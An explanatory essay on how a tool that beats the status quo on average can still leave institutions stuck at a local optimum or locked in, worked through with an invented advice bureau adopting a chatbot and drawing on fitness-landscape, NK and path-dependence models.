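# Local optima in technology adoption: how a tool that beats the status quo on average can leave institutions worse off

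## How a tool can help on average and still leave an institution worse off

A local optimum is an arrangement that no single small change can improve, although a larger change could. The term comes from mathematics, where it describes a peak that is higher than everything near it but lower than some other peak. A hospital, court or advice service can reach a local optimum by making one sensible improvement after another until it is still mediocre but every further small change seems to make it worse.

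Institutions usually buy a new tool because they expect it to do better than the service it replaces, and they are often right. The institution may still end up doing worse than before, doing worse than it could have with a different choice, or being more likely to fail under strain. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### The climber in fog

Computer scientists teach local optima with a search method called hill climbing. In *Advanced Search*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Liang compares the method to climbing in fog. The height of the ground represents how good an arrangement is. The climber sees only the spots within one step, moves to the highest of them, and repeats this until no neighbouring spot is higher than her own. She is then at the top of a hill, but she cannot tell whether a taller one stands across the valley, and she would have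 to walk downhill to find out.

Whoever sets up the search has to define what counts as one step, and Liang calls this choice the real ingenuity of the method. For an institution, the definition depends on who is choosing. A manager with a yearly equipment budget can buy software in one step but cannot hire, retrain and reorganise in one. A funder with a five-year grant might be able to do all of these in a single step, and so reach a better but very different arrangement. Calling a service stuck in a local optimum therefore means little without specifying who is choosing and how much they can change in one step.

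### An advice bureau considers a chatbot

In an invented example, an advice bureau that helps people with debts, benefits and tenancies takes on 100 cases a week and resolves 60. A chatbot would resolve 70. A rebuilt bureau, in which senior advisers took the difficult cases and staff made follow-up visits, would resolve 85. These figures apply only to ordinary weeks, and a week of crisis would need separate ones.

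The status quo is the service as it was just before the tool arrived, with its actual faults. Here it is the bureau that resolves 60 cases and leaves 40 people a week with unsolved problems. Arguments about AI often compare it with a better service than the one that existed. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from each other, and they call current systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects in an abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* that their unstated baseline seems to be institutions as they ought to work. Someone who cannot get a competent lawyer is often choosing between imperfect help from AI and no help.

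Perlman is right about the baseline, but the figure of 60 leaves out something that Hartzog and Silbey care about. They define an institution as the norms and values that circulate in a field such as medicine or education, the "rules of the game", and treat organisations as the material form of those rules. In these terms the bureau is an organisation, and the institution is the practice of giving advice, with rules such as that an adviser is honest about a weak case, that a junior learns by sitting in with a senior, and that somebody answers for a mistake. A weekly count of resolved cases may stay level for a long time while such rules decay. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the legal journal Jotwell in April 2026, values Hartzog and Silbey's attack on AI for its attention to these norms and values, and finds Perlman's "compared to what" reply somewhat beside the point.

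The 85-case bureau raises the opposite worry, that it is unrealistic. It counts as a reachable alternative only if the institution could have built it from the status quo with known means. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized the "nirvana approach", which compares an existing arrangement with an ideal instead of with another real arrangement; Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes the passage. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, proposes a similar test, which he calls remediableness. Under this test, an existing arrangement is presumed efficient unless someone can describe a better feasible one and put it in place with an expected net gain, after counting the cost of the change. Critics can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles are unfair, for instance that an incumbent firm preyed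 on its competitors.

The result of this test depends on when one applies it. If the rebuild, spread over the years, costs the equivalent of 10 resolved cases a week, and we leave aside the chatbot's own price, the rebuilt bureau nets 75 cases a week against the chatbot's 70, so a well-informed bureau would rebuild. But if the bureau adopts the chatbot first and loses its experienced advisers, rebuilding also requires recruiting and training new ones. That raises the cost of the rebuild to 20 and lowers the net figure to 65, so keeping the chatbot becomes the correct decision. This is lock-in, a state in which past adoption makes leaving cost more than choosing differently at the start would have. By Williamson's criterion, the chatbot is efficient once adopted, even though it was the inferior choice beforehand.

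### Three senses of "worse off"

The bureau is worse off than before if it resolves fewer than 60 cases a week. The chatbot initially adds ten, so the weekly total must later fall by more than ten. The climber never steps down, so she can lose height only if the ground sinks under her. At the bureau, perhaps the advisers who used to catch the chatbot's errors have left, or people with complicated problems have stopped coming.

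The bureau is worse off than it could have been if it resolves 70 when it could have resolved 85. This is the only one of the three senses that can describe a strict local optimum, and it does so only if no single small change would raise the 70. That is plausible if the parts of the rebuild help only when combined. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) states the same two conditions for science as a whole: no small modification of present theories brings a significant improvement, and a fundamentally different framework would do better. The second condition is much harder to establish. For fluid dynamics, Mabrok points to lattice Boltzmann methods, which simulate a fluid as particles on a grid and often capture complex flows more naturally than methods based on the standard equations. This makes them a good rival for some problems, but is far from showing that a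 better framework exists for science as a whole.

The old bureau fell even further short of 85. So the chatbot has done harm in this second sense only if it made the rebuild less likely or more expensive. If nobody was ever going to pay for senior advisers and visits, the chatbot did no such harm, and the bureau solves ten more problems a week because of it.

Even when no better arrangement is within reach, a bureau can become less resilient while its average performance rises. Resilience here means the ability of a service to keep working, or recover, under conditions it was not tuned for. Woods (2015) groups the technical uses of the word around four concepts, including rebound from trauma, robustness, and "graceful extensibility", the opposite of brittleness. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, links graceful extensibility to systems that continue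 to function when challenged. Much of a bureau's resilience comes from its fallback, which is the staff, skills and procedures that can do the work when the tool fails.

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* gives a reason to expect this kind of loss. In their theory, systems tuned for high output in the face of a known hazard become robust to that hazard but hypersensitive to design flaws and surprises. The standard example is a forest with firebreaks laid out for the usual pattern of sparks, which has excellent yields until that pattern changes. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman and Girvan (2002) replied that a more cautious design that avoids total ruin is more robust than the fully tuned one, even when the designer makes no errors. On this account, fragility comes from maximising the average alone. A bureau could adopt the chatbot and pay to keep a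 fallback, though this would make ordinary weeks more expensive.

### The argument in four premises

The case against a tool that works runs as follows.

1. The tool beats the status quo on average.
2. Adoption changes staff, skills, demand or the behaviour of rivals.
3. Those changes cost more than the tool gains, or they block something better.
4. The changes are hard to undo.

The first premise is false if the tool shows no gain in a fair comparison, which uses the same mix of cases and the same definition of "resolved". In that case, the bureau bought a bad tool, which is enough to explain its disappointment without a theory of local optima.

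*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) states the second premise in general terms. A common model in machine learning assumes a fixed probability P(s′|s,a) that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Once people respond to a deployed system that follows a policy π, the probability becomes P<sub>π</sub>(s′|s,a), which depends on the system itself, so results on past data no longer reliably predict results in use. The responses come from individuals, as when pilots who rely on autopilot lose flying skill; from organisations, as when recruiters change their criteria after software starts screening applicants; and from other algorithms, as when pricing programs learn against each other. In the bureau's case, a trial that ran the chatbot alongside a full staff of advisers would measure 70 under conditions that may not last once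 the bureau adopts the chatbot.

This premise fails where little changes in response to the tool, so that the advisers stay and keep in practice and clients bring the same problems as before. An institution that used the tool only where it helps and left everything else alone would never do worse, but it may not be able to keep to that policy. Williamson makes the same kind of argument about mergers. If a firm that buys its supplier could let the supplier run as before and intervene only when that brings a net gain, bigger firms would always beat smaller ones. They do not, he argues, because none of the promises involved is self-enforcing. The buyer controls the accounts, and neglect comes to light late. A bureau's promise to keep its senior advisers in practice has a similar weakness, since any budget round could end it and nobody would see the damage at once.

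The third premise, about size and direction, fails if the losses stay under ten cases a week and the rebuild is no further off than before. It also fails if the responses are good ones, for example if advisers spend the time the chatbot saves them on routine letters on hard cases. "Something better" could also mean more technology. *The partial adoption trap* (2026), a mathematical model of AI in health care, has two stable outcomes: everyone adopts the technology fully, or everyone adopts it partially. From most starting points, the model reaches the partial outcome. Under the model's assumptions, escaping that trap requires fuller adoption rather than a return to the old service.

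The fourth premise is what makes the loss lasting rather than temporary. If the bureau can cancel the contract and rehire at roughly the old cost, the argument is much weaker. *Changing the Game* (2026) explains why better results elsewhere may not be enough to make people change: an inherited arrangement persists because it is an equilibrium, a pattern that each party has reason to follow as long as the others do. A subsidy for new machinery can fail when a whole supply network still works to the old standards. The same inertia also protects the status quo, and may be why nobody rebuilt the 60-case bureau years ago. Past attempts can also lower the barriers to change. In *The partial adoption trap*, an attempt at full adoption that crosses a threshold and then fails still makes the next attempt permanently cheaper.

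### The case for taking the small step

Most improvements in history were small steps, and refusing them for the sake of an ideal that never comes also leads to deaths and wasted money. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) studied all private non-farm businesses in the United States from 1983 to 2013 and concluded that most growth came from established firms and from improvements to existing products. *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?*, NBER's summary of the working paper, attributes about 25 percent of growth to creative destruction, in which new products displace a competitor's. An improvement to an existing product can be large, and growth figures cannot show what firms missed, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general suspicion of refinement. According to Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, the political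 scientist Charles Lindblom argued that the pace of change is the size of the steps times their frequency, so frequent small changes can bring faster progress than a rare big one.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compared the lives saved by introducing self-driving cars early and late. In one scenario, cars 10 percent safer than the average human driver went on sale in 2020, improved to about 90 percent safer by 2035, and had saved 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, and the total was 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures modelled. This is because the cars improve faster the more miles they drive, which is the reverse of the second premise. Nidhi Kalra, one of the researchers, still thought the right moment lay somewhere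 between the two scenarios, because public anger over a single crash could halt the industry.

Neither scenario came about. Waymo instead ran its own ride-hailing fleet. By June 2026 the fleet had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a large gain in safety, but it doesn't show whether selling self-driving cars in 2020 that were barely safer than human drivers would have saved more people.

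Trivedi and colleagues respond to the demand for evidence of harm by citing the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's consequences become undeniable only once it is entrenched and hard to correct. The warning is fair, but it applies to every new tool, good or bad, so it cannot help the bureau decide which ones to refuse.

The bureau can at least calculate what it loses by refusing the chatbot, which is 520 resolved cases a year. In the worst case, adopting the chatbot rules out the rebuild for good. Ignoring the cost of rebuilding, refusal then leads to 85 resolved cases a week with probability p and 60 otherwise, an average of 60 + 25p. That exceeds the chatbot's 70 only if p is greater than 0.4, and any delay before the rebuild raises this threshold. If the chatbot doesn't change the chance of a rebuild, refusing it is never better. A bureau that has asked for money to rebuild five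 years in a row and got nothing should probably buy the chatbot.

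## Why improving one step at a time can get stuck

The idea of a landscape with many peaks goes back to the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who drew one in 1932 to explain his mathematical theory of evolution to a congress of geneticists. Each point on his contour map stood for a combination of genes, and its height showed how well an organism with those genes fares. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, quotes Wright's description of the problem. Selection easily carries a species to the nearest peak, but higher peaks may lie across valleys, and selection works against every step down. Wright thought a species needs "some trial and error mechanism on a grand scale" to cross.

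The mechanism Sewall Wright proposed relied on small, partly separate populations. In a small population, chance can spread slightly harmful genes, so a few groups become less fit, and one of them may end up at the foot of a higher peak. Selection then takes that group to the top, and migrants carry its genes to the others. Seventy years later, biologists had still not settled how often this happens; Coyne, Barton and Turelli argued against it in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* (1997). Institutions can do this deliberately. A funder with twenty advice bureaus can let two of them do worse for a while and have the rest copy whatever works, whereas a bureau on its own has to bear the whole loss.

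### Counting the peaks

*Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) calculates how many peaks to expect. N features, each either present or absent, make 2<sup>N</sup> arrangements, and each arrangement has N neighbours that differ from it in one feature. Suppose the heights of the arrangements are random and independent. An arrangement is a local peak if it is higher than all N of its neighbours. It and its neighbours are each equally likely to be the highest, so its chance of being a peak is 1/(N + 1), and the expected number of peaks is 2<sup>N</sup>/(N + 1). That gives 2 peaks for three features and about 93 for ten. If the climber can change up to two of the ten features at once, the expected number falls to about 18.

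On such a landscape, a climber who starts at the bottom and always moves to the best neighbouring spot stops after fewer than two steps on average. Kauffman and Levin also found that, for a wide class of systems, the peaks within reach fall closer to the landscape's average height as the systems become more complex.

Random heights are an extreme case of Kauffman's NK model, which grew out of this work and lets the researcher choose how rugged the landscape is. N is again the number of features, and K is the number of other features that affect each feature's contribution. The contribution c<sub>i</sub> of feature i has one value for each of the 2<sup>K+1</sup> combinations of its own state and the states of those K others, and the computer draws these values at random. The height, or fitness, of an arrangement is the average of the contributions, (c<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>N</sub>)/N. When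 K is 0, each feature has one setting that is better regardless of the others, so there is one peak and the climber always reaches it. When K is N − 1, changing any feature redraws every contribution, so the heights are random and the formula above applies.

Real organisations fall well short of that extreme. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007), in *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, collected published maps of how firms' activities affect one another. The maps had 18 to 48 activities, and K ranged only from 2.2 to 3.5. For product designs, N ranged from 13 to 111 and K from 1.4 to 6.8. A ten-feature organisation therefore probably faces fewer than 93 peaks. The number of peaks also depends on which features affect which. In Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulations, rearranging the interactions without adding any could change the number of peaks more than tenfold.

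The management scholar Daniel Levinthal applied the model to organisations in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). Each simulated organisation was a string of N attributes, with fitness defined as above, and each attribute interacted with its neighbours. Organisations improved by local search while selection acted on the population. On landscapes with several peaks, an organisation's form at its founding had a lasting effect because it influenced which peak the organisation found. When the environment changed, tightly coupled organisations, whose attributes interact strongly, failed at high rates, and their survival was associated with successful "reorientation". Loosely coupled organisations could adapt by local steps, and their survival was less strongly linked to reorientation.

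### The bureau's eight arrangements

The advice bureau can serve as a very small landscape, with three yes/no features and so eight possible arrangements. Its manager decides whether clients go to a chatbot first, whether senior advisers take the difficult cases, and whether staff make follow-up visits.

| Code | Chatbot first | Senior advisers | Follow-up visits | Cases resolved per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
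| 000 | no | no | no | 60 |
| 100 | yes | no | no | 70 |
| 010 | no | yes | no | 55 |
| 001 | no | no | yes | 58 |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | 66 |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | 68 |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | 85 |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | 80 |

On a fixed budget, hiring senior advisers means having fewer advisers, and without visits their difficult cases stall for lack of documents. Without senior advisers, visits take up the time of junior staff, who cannot do much with what they find. So from the status quo (000), adding senior advisers lowers the total to 55 and adding visits lowers it to 58. The chatbot is the only single change that helps. Once the bureau has it, any single change lowers the total: adding senior advisers gives 66, adding visits gives 68, and dropping the chatbot returns it to 60. The bureau is at a local peak. The highest arrangement, 011, has senior advisers and visits but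 no chatbot, so it differs from the bureau's arrangement in all three features.

A bureau that had opened with only senior advisers would resolve 55 cases, the fewest in the table. Its best single change would be to add visits, which would raise the total to 85, the best result. Levinthal's point about founding forms still holds here, even though this bureau had the worst starting point.

The easiest way out for the bureau with the chatbot is to add visits (68), then senior advisers (80), and then drop the chatbot (85). The easiest route from the status quo is to add visits (58) and then senior advisers (85). Both routes dip two cases below their starting points, so adopting the chatbot leaves the valley equally deep. It does add a third step and reduce the gain from 25 extra cases to 15, but the move would still be worthwhile at the original rebuilding cost of 10 a week. The bureau became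 locked in because it lost its experienced advisers, which doubled that cost, and the table does not include this loss. A fixed landscape can explain why the bureau stops at 70, but explaining why adoption makes leaving harder requires something that changes after adoption. One example is increasing returns, where a technology becomes more worth adopting the more others have adopted it.

A manager can also easily miss this trap, or see one that isn't there. If adding visits to the chatbot brought the total to 71 cases instead of 68, each step would be an improvement, from 70 to 71, 80 and 85, and she wouldn't be stuck. With 100 cases coming in each week, chance typically moves the total by four or five, so she would need about ten months under each arrangement to tell 68 from 70 with reasonable confidence. Few services keep records that could prove they are at a local peak. Even a small dip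 can be dangerous if a funder reacts to it. *Myopia of Selection* (Levinthal and Posen, 2007) examines how selection can remove organisations whose performance falls while they are still adapting.

### Practices that work only together

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call two practices complementary when adopting one raises the gain from the other. Without the chatbot, visits reduce the bureau's total by two cases if it has no senior advisers and add 30 if it has them. A pilot scheme that tests each practice separately would reject both. *The interpretations and uses of fitness landscapes in the social sciences*, a survey of the field by Gerrits and Marks, describes a study of a real company, the shoemaker Geox. The study traced the firm's advantage to combinations of complementary activities, which were hard for rivals to copy even if they could copy each activity separately.

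In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved the theorem of the second best, which says that if an economy cannot satisfy one of the conditions for the best outcome, satisfying all the others is in general no longer the best policy. Suppose the bureau cannot hire senior advisers. The four remaining arrangements resolve 60, 70, 58 and 68 cases. The best of them has a chatbot and no visits, while the ideal bureau, which resolves 85 cases, has visits and no chatbot. A reformer who copied the part of the ideal still available would add visits and resolve only 58 cases. The theorem can therefore also support adopting the chatbot when the bureau cannot hire senior advisers.

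Finding out which options are feasible takes time away from ordinary work. James March, who studied how organisations learn, described this in 1991 as a conflict between exploration, the search for new possibilities, and exploitation, the refinement of what already works. Exploitation brings results sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that repeats what has worked tends to explore too little.

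A gambler can choose between two slot machines. One pays 7 coins on every pull. The other pays either 4 every time or 9 every time, with equal chances, and she doesn't know which. With one pull left, she should take the 7, since the unknown machine pays 6.5 on average. With ten pulls left, she should try the unknown machine once and then stay with whichever is better, which earns 78.5 coins on average, compared with 70 from using only the known machine. A manager whose contract ends this year is closer to the gambler with one pull left, and so has less reason to try something unfamiliar.

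### Hospital tools that change little

The bureau has a manager who can decide to accept a dip, but in a hospital, the people who would have to change may each have a good reason not to. Ercole (2026), in *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI*, uses a simple game to explain why AI tools that save time on individual tasks may do little for the hospital as a whole. Each ward chooses whether to reveal its free beds or hold them back. Revealing them helps patients move through the hospital, but it brings the ward new admissions and more work. If the other wards hold back, one ward's openness hardly improves the flow, so that ward does best to hold back too. When every ward holds back, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no ward can do better by changing its choice alone.

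This example uses invented numbers to show how three kinds of AI affect the game. Suppose opening beds means 5 units of work and risk for a ward, and holding them back means 2.

- A tool that saves effort, such as one that writes up notes, might take 1 off both costs. That leaves 4 against 1, and the wards still hold back.
- A tool that makes hidden beds visible adds an expected penalty pF to holding back, where p is the chance that the hospital notices and acts, and F is the penalty. It changes behaviour only if pF exceeds 3. If the hospital acts on one case in five, the penalty has to be more than 15, and Ercole adds that wards may learn to avoid detection.
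- A system that automatically sends extra staff to any ward that opens beds might cut the cost of opening to 1. Wards then open them without any monitoring.

Ercole says that AI of the third kind is not yet common in health care, and that it is defined by the hospital's promise to share the risk, not by the software. His conclusion that the other two kinds usually get absorbed into existing behaviour depends on the size of the effects. A tool that made it much easier to open beds, but no easier to hold them back, would also change the outcome, and software that speeds up discharge paperwork might do that in some wards. The paper presents no data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does give hospitals a reason to check, before buying a tool, whether it changes what is in each ward's interest or only speeds up the present routine.

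### How well the picture fits

The landscape model has been checked against data more in biology than in management. Kauffman and Levin calculated that antibodies should need at most about ten improving mutations to reach a local peak during an immune response, and the available data suggested six to eight. Gerrits and Marks found that organisation and management researchers, with few exceptions, neither based such simulations on real data nor checked the results against real cases. *Balancing the perceptions of NK modelling with critical insights* (Arend, 2022) lists two dozen doubtful assumptions in this research.

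One assumption is that each arrangement has a single height. The bureau's funder may count resolved cases, while its clients care more about the hard ones. Suppose the 60 cases resolved before the chatbot include 10 hard ones, and the 70 resolved with it include only 5. If a hard case counts as four ordinary ones, the bureau scored 90 before the chatbot and 85 with it. The chatbot was a step down by that measure, so a manager who relied on the measure would not have bought it.

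The standard model also assumes that the landscape is fixed. Kauffman and Levin warned that real landscapes shift with the environment, and that the fitness of a set of genes can depend on how common it is. A shift can help an organisation escape a local optimum or leave it worse off. For example, a new benefits rule that made visits slightly more useful could raise the 68 to 71 and open the uphill path. Levinthal studied changing environments, but the case against tools that work depends on a more specific kind of change, in which the landscape shifts because the bureau adopted the chatbot.

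Pigliucci reports an objection from biology that the problem of crossing valleys may come entirely from drawing the map in two dimensions. Wright himself estimated that an accurate map would need about 9,000. Later work by Sergey Gavrilets suggests that a map with so many dimensions may have ways around the valleys. The formula for random landscapes offers some support for this, since an arrangement with three features has a 1 in 4 chance of being a peak and one with ten has only a 1 in 11 chance. A bureau has far more than three features, and an unlisted one, such as its opening hours, might offer a way up from 70.

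Organisations also change several things at once. A manager who introduced senior advisers and visits together would go from 60 to 85. If she already had the chatbot, adding both would take her from 70 to 80, and dropping the chatbot would then take her to 85. She may also accept a temporary loss because she has reason to expect the two practices to work together. *The Value of Moderate Obsession* models such firms, which follow a preferred direction as well as nearby payoffs. Arend objects that when NK studies allow large jumps, they treat them as random redraws or as free and perfect copies of a rival, although real reorganisations are slow and expensive.

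Considering everything at once is not always better, either. In the simulations in *Dealing with complexity* (2015), organisations that widened their search in smaller steps could end up with better systems. This worked especially well when they considered the most influential elements first and the most dependent ones later, but the advantage could disappear under time pressure.

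## Why an adopted tool becomes hard to leave

A small mathematical model by the economist Brian Arthur is the best-known explanation of why a technology gets harder to leave after people adopt it. Arthur set out the first version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published a revised version as a journal article in 1989.

### A queue of adopters

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, so they cannot wait. Each takes whichever technology gives her the higher return that day and keeps it. Half of them, called R, would prefer A if nobody had adopted either technology, and the other half, called S, would prefer B. The two types arrive in random order.

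| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | a<sub>R</sub> + r·n<sub>A</sub> | b<sub>R</sub> + r·n<sub>B</sub> |
| S | a<sub>S</sub> + s·n<sub>A</sub> | b<sub>S</sub> + s·n<sub>B</sub> |

Here n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, and r and s measure how much each earlier adoption adds to the payoff. According to Arthur, earlier adoptions add to the payoff because a standard is more useful when others share it and because experience with a technology leads to better versions of it.

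A's lead is d = n<sub>A</sub> − n<sub>B</sub>. At first every R takes A and every S takes B, so d wanders up and down like a running count of heads minus tails. If A gets far enough ahead, it pays even an S more than B does. This happens when d exceeds (b<sub>S</sub> − a<sub>S</sub>)/s. In the same way, an R goes over to B when d falls below −(a<sub>R</sub> − b<sub>R</sub>)/r. Past either line every newcomer picks the leader, so the lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short guide to the mathematics, calls such a line an absorbing barrier, a point of no return. The count always reaches one of the two barriers in the end, and the chance that A wins is

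s(a<sub>R</sub> − b<sub>R</sub>) / [s(a<sub>R</sub> − b<sub>R</sub>) + r(b<sub>S</sub> − a<sub>S</sub>)].

Suppose that many advice bureaus choose between two chatbots, one bureau at a time in random order, and that each earlier adoption of a chatbot lets it resolve one more case a week. Half of the bureaus handle mostly debts and would resolve 6 more cases a week with A than with B if the two were equally popular. The other half handle mostly tenancies and would resolve 3 more with B. A bureau that finds the two equal takes the more popular one. Tenancy bureaus therefore start choosing A once it leads by 3 adoptions, and debt bureaus start choosing B once it leads by 6. From then on, every bureau chooses the same chatbot. It takes an average of 18 adoptions to reach that point. A is better for the field as a whole, because debt bureaus gain more from it than tenancy bureaus lose, but B still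 wins one time in three. Even someone who knew every payoff could not predict the winner without knowing the order in which the bureaus would choose.

A small subsidy can decide which technology wins while the competition is still close. Once one technology has won, Arthur argues, small subsidies change nothing and large ones drive the leader out. Two technologies can coexist if their payoffs level off or fall as adoption grows, as with hydroelectric power, where the good dam sites run out.

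A worse technology can also win without luck. The 1989 article has a table of payoffs for identical adopters. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce the table in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) to criticise it.

| Earlier adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
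| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 34 |

The first adopter takes A because it is worth 10 to her and B is worth 4. Her choice makes A slightly better for the next adopter, who takes it too. After a hundred adoptions, A is worth 20. B would have been worth 34 if everyone had chosen it, but it is still worth 4 because nobody has. How bad this is depends on the size of the group. If the value each adopter gets is fixed when she adopts, A has the higher total until there are 70 adopters, when the totals are equal, so a group of 50 was right to choose A.

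### The typewriter keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, offered the typewriter as a real case. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to make the typing bars jam less often, and the Remington factory made about a thousand of his machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. In the 1930s August Dvorak introduced a reportedly much faster layout, and David repeated a claim that typists who retrained on it would recover the cost within ten days. The layout still failed because Dvorak machines were rare, so few people trained on them, which kept the machines rare.

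*Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.Net, lists three conditions from David for this kind of lock-in: parts that have to fit together, increasing returns, and investment that is hard to reverse. The keyboard meets all three because a typist's skill has to match the machine, each new typist makes the common machine more useful to employers, and typists can't resell their training.

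The QWERTY keyboard is good evidence that an early standard can outlast the reason for it, since the typebars that jammed are long gone, but it is weak evidence that anyone gave up something much better. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the best evidence for the Dvorak layout came from a wartime US Navy trial in which Dvorak himself was apparently involved. They contrasted it with a 1956 trial for the US government, in which typists retrained on Dvorak made less progress than typists who got extra practice on QWERTY. David accused them of misrepresenting the history, while Lewin, who reviewed the dispute in 2001, was largely appreciative of their work.

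Liebowitz and Margolis say that people in such disputes confuse three different claims, which they call degrees of path dependence. All three could apply to a bureau that has kept its chatbot for years.

- First-degree: the old choice still binds the bureau but did no harm, because nothing better was available.
- Second-degree: something else would have been better, but nobody could have known it at the time. The manager may have tested senior advisers and follow-up visits only separately, and had no reason to suspect that they work well together.
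- Third-degree: the manager knew about the 85, could have paid for the rebuild, and bought the chatbot anyway.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree path dependence as a failure, because only there was a remedy feasible. This is Williamson's test, which they also apply to remedies that were available only in the past. The line between the second and third degrees is less clear than it looks in the list. A joint trial of advisers and visits might have cost the manager very little, but they treat regrets about missing knowledge that somebody could have paid for as second-degree.

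### Who would sponsor the better option

Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, and they use Arthur's table to explain why. If payoffs depend on how many people adopt in the end, and everyone knows the table, a group of more than thirty can agree on B. They are right that everyone choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, but so is everyone choosing A, since a person who moves to B alone gets 4. Even if everyone knows the table, somebody therefore has to bring the group together.

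Their answer is an owner. Whoever owns B can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money from those who come later. In the table this would be cheap. Paying the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each costs 90, and it makes B as attractive as an untried A. With a hundred adopters B creates payoffs of 1,750 in total against 1,450 for A, so its owner can outbid A's. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, which counts eleven columns of the table against ten for A.)

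Video recorders are their example of a market that left an early leader. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette, which could record for longer. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months of its 1977 launch there, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. The product tests they cite give little support to the popular belief that Betamax had the better picture.

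Laboratory experiments point the same way. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between two platforms, and groups moved to the better one even when the worse one had a head start. In later experiments with Dylan Minor, both platforms survived when they suited different people, but the market tipped to the better one when its advantage was clear. Large groups can still fail to coordinate. In a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, each person's reward depended on the lowest effort anyone in the group made. Pairs mostly reached the best outcome, while groups of 14 to 16 slid to the worst. Moreover, participants in platform experiments can usually see what each platform pays and switch at no cost, which a hospital or an advice bureau cannot do.

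The argument about owners works against the bureau, because a company owns the chatbot and can offer a free first year. Nobody owns the practice of combining senior advisers with follow-up visits, so nobody would profit from subsidising the first bureaus to try it. A public funder could subsidise them, but it would have to justify the expense from its own budget and could not recover the money from later adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) make a similar qualification in their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*. They found no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets, but wrote that "in nonmarket contexts less is known."

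### What holds a public service in place

With the chatbot in place, the rebuild would gain the bureau 15 cases a week, against an original loss of 10. If that loss grows by more than 5, the bureau will keep the chatbot instead of rebuilding, and in a public service this can happen in several ways.

Losing staff makes a tool hard to leave, as the bureau has already found. A bureau that stops hiring juniors can save money for some time without visible damage, but if a junior needs five years to become a senior adviser, the bureau can't train a replacement in a single year, however much it spends. It can try to hire one of the few who remain elsewhere, but that competition raises their pay and leaves another bureau short.

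Contracts and data formats tie the service to one supplier. The bureau takes on 5,200 cases a year, so after three years the chatbot's system holds 15,600 case histories. If the supplier stores them in its own format and a person needs fifteen minutes to convert each one, leaving takes 3,900 hours, about two years of work for one employee. The amount of conversion work grows every week, whether or not the chatbot improves.

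An institution may break a rule by returning to its old way of working. A funder that sees chatbots answer within two minutes may make two minutes the standard for every advice bureau it funds. Human advisers cannot meet that standard, so a bureau that returned to them would fail its inspection even if it resolved more cases. The people who could change the rule work outside the bureau and are not harmed by keeping it.

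Users change their habits too. Clients learn to ask the chatbot questions at midnight from their phones, and the housing office sends people a link instead of ringing an adviser. When the bureau reopens its front desk, few people come at first, so the desk looks like a waste of money. But some clients are better off with the chatbot, such as one who works nights and prefers to write then, and the bureau should count what she would lose if it were withdrawn.

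Finally, some groups profit from the tool. If it were removed, the supplier would lose a whole contract and the manager who bought the chatbot would lose some of her reputation, while each client would gain only a slightly better chance of a good answer. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* argues that small groups organise more easily than large ones, so the supplier will lobby to keep the chatbot and meet little organised opposition from clients.

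A tool that is hard to leave may still be worth keeping. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a firm is right to keep an old machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. Leaving can also become easier. A contract that guarantees the records in an open format removes most of the 3,900 hours of work that leaving takes, and some institutions have gone back to their earlier methods after years with a tool.

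### Adoption forced by rivals

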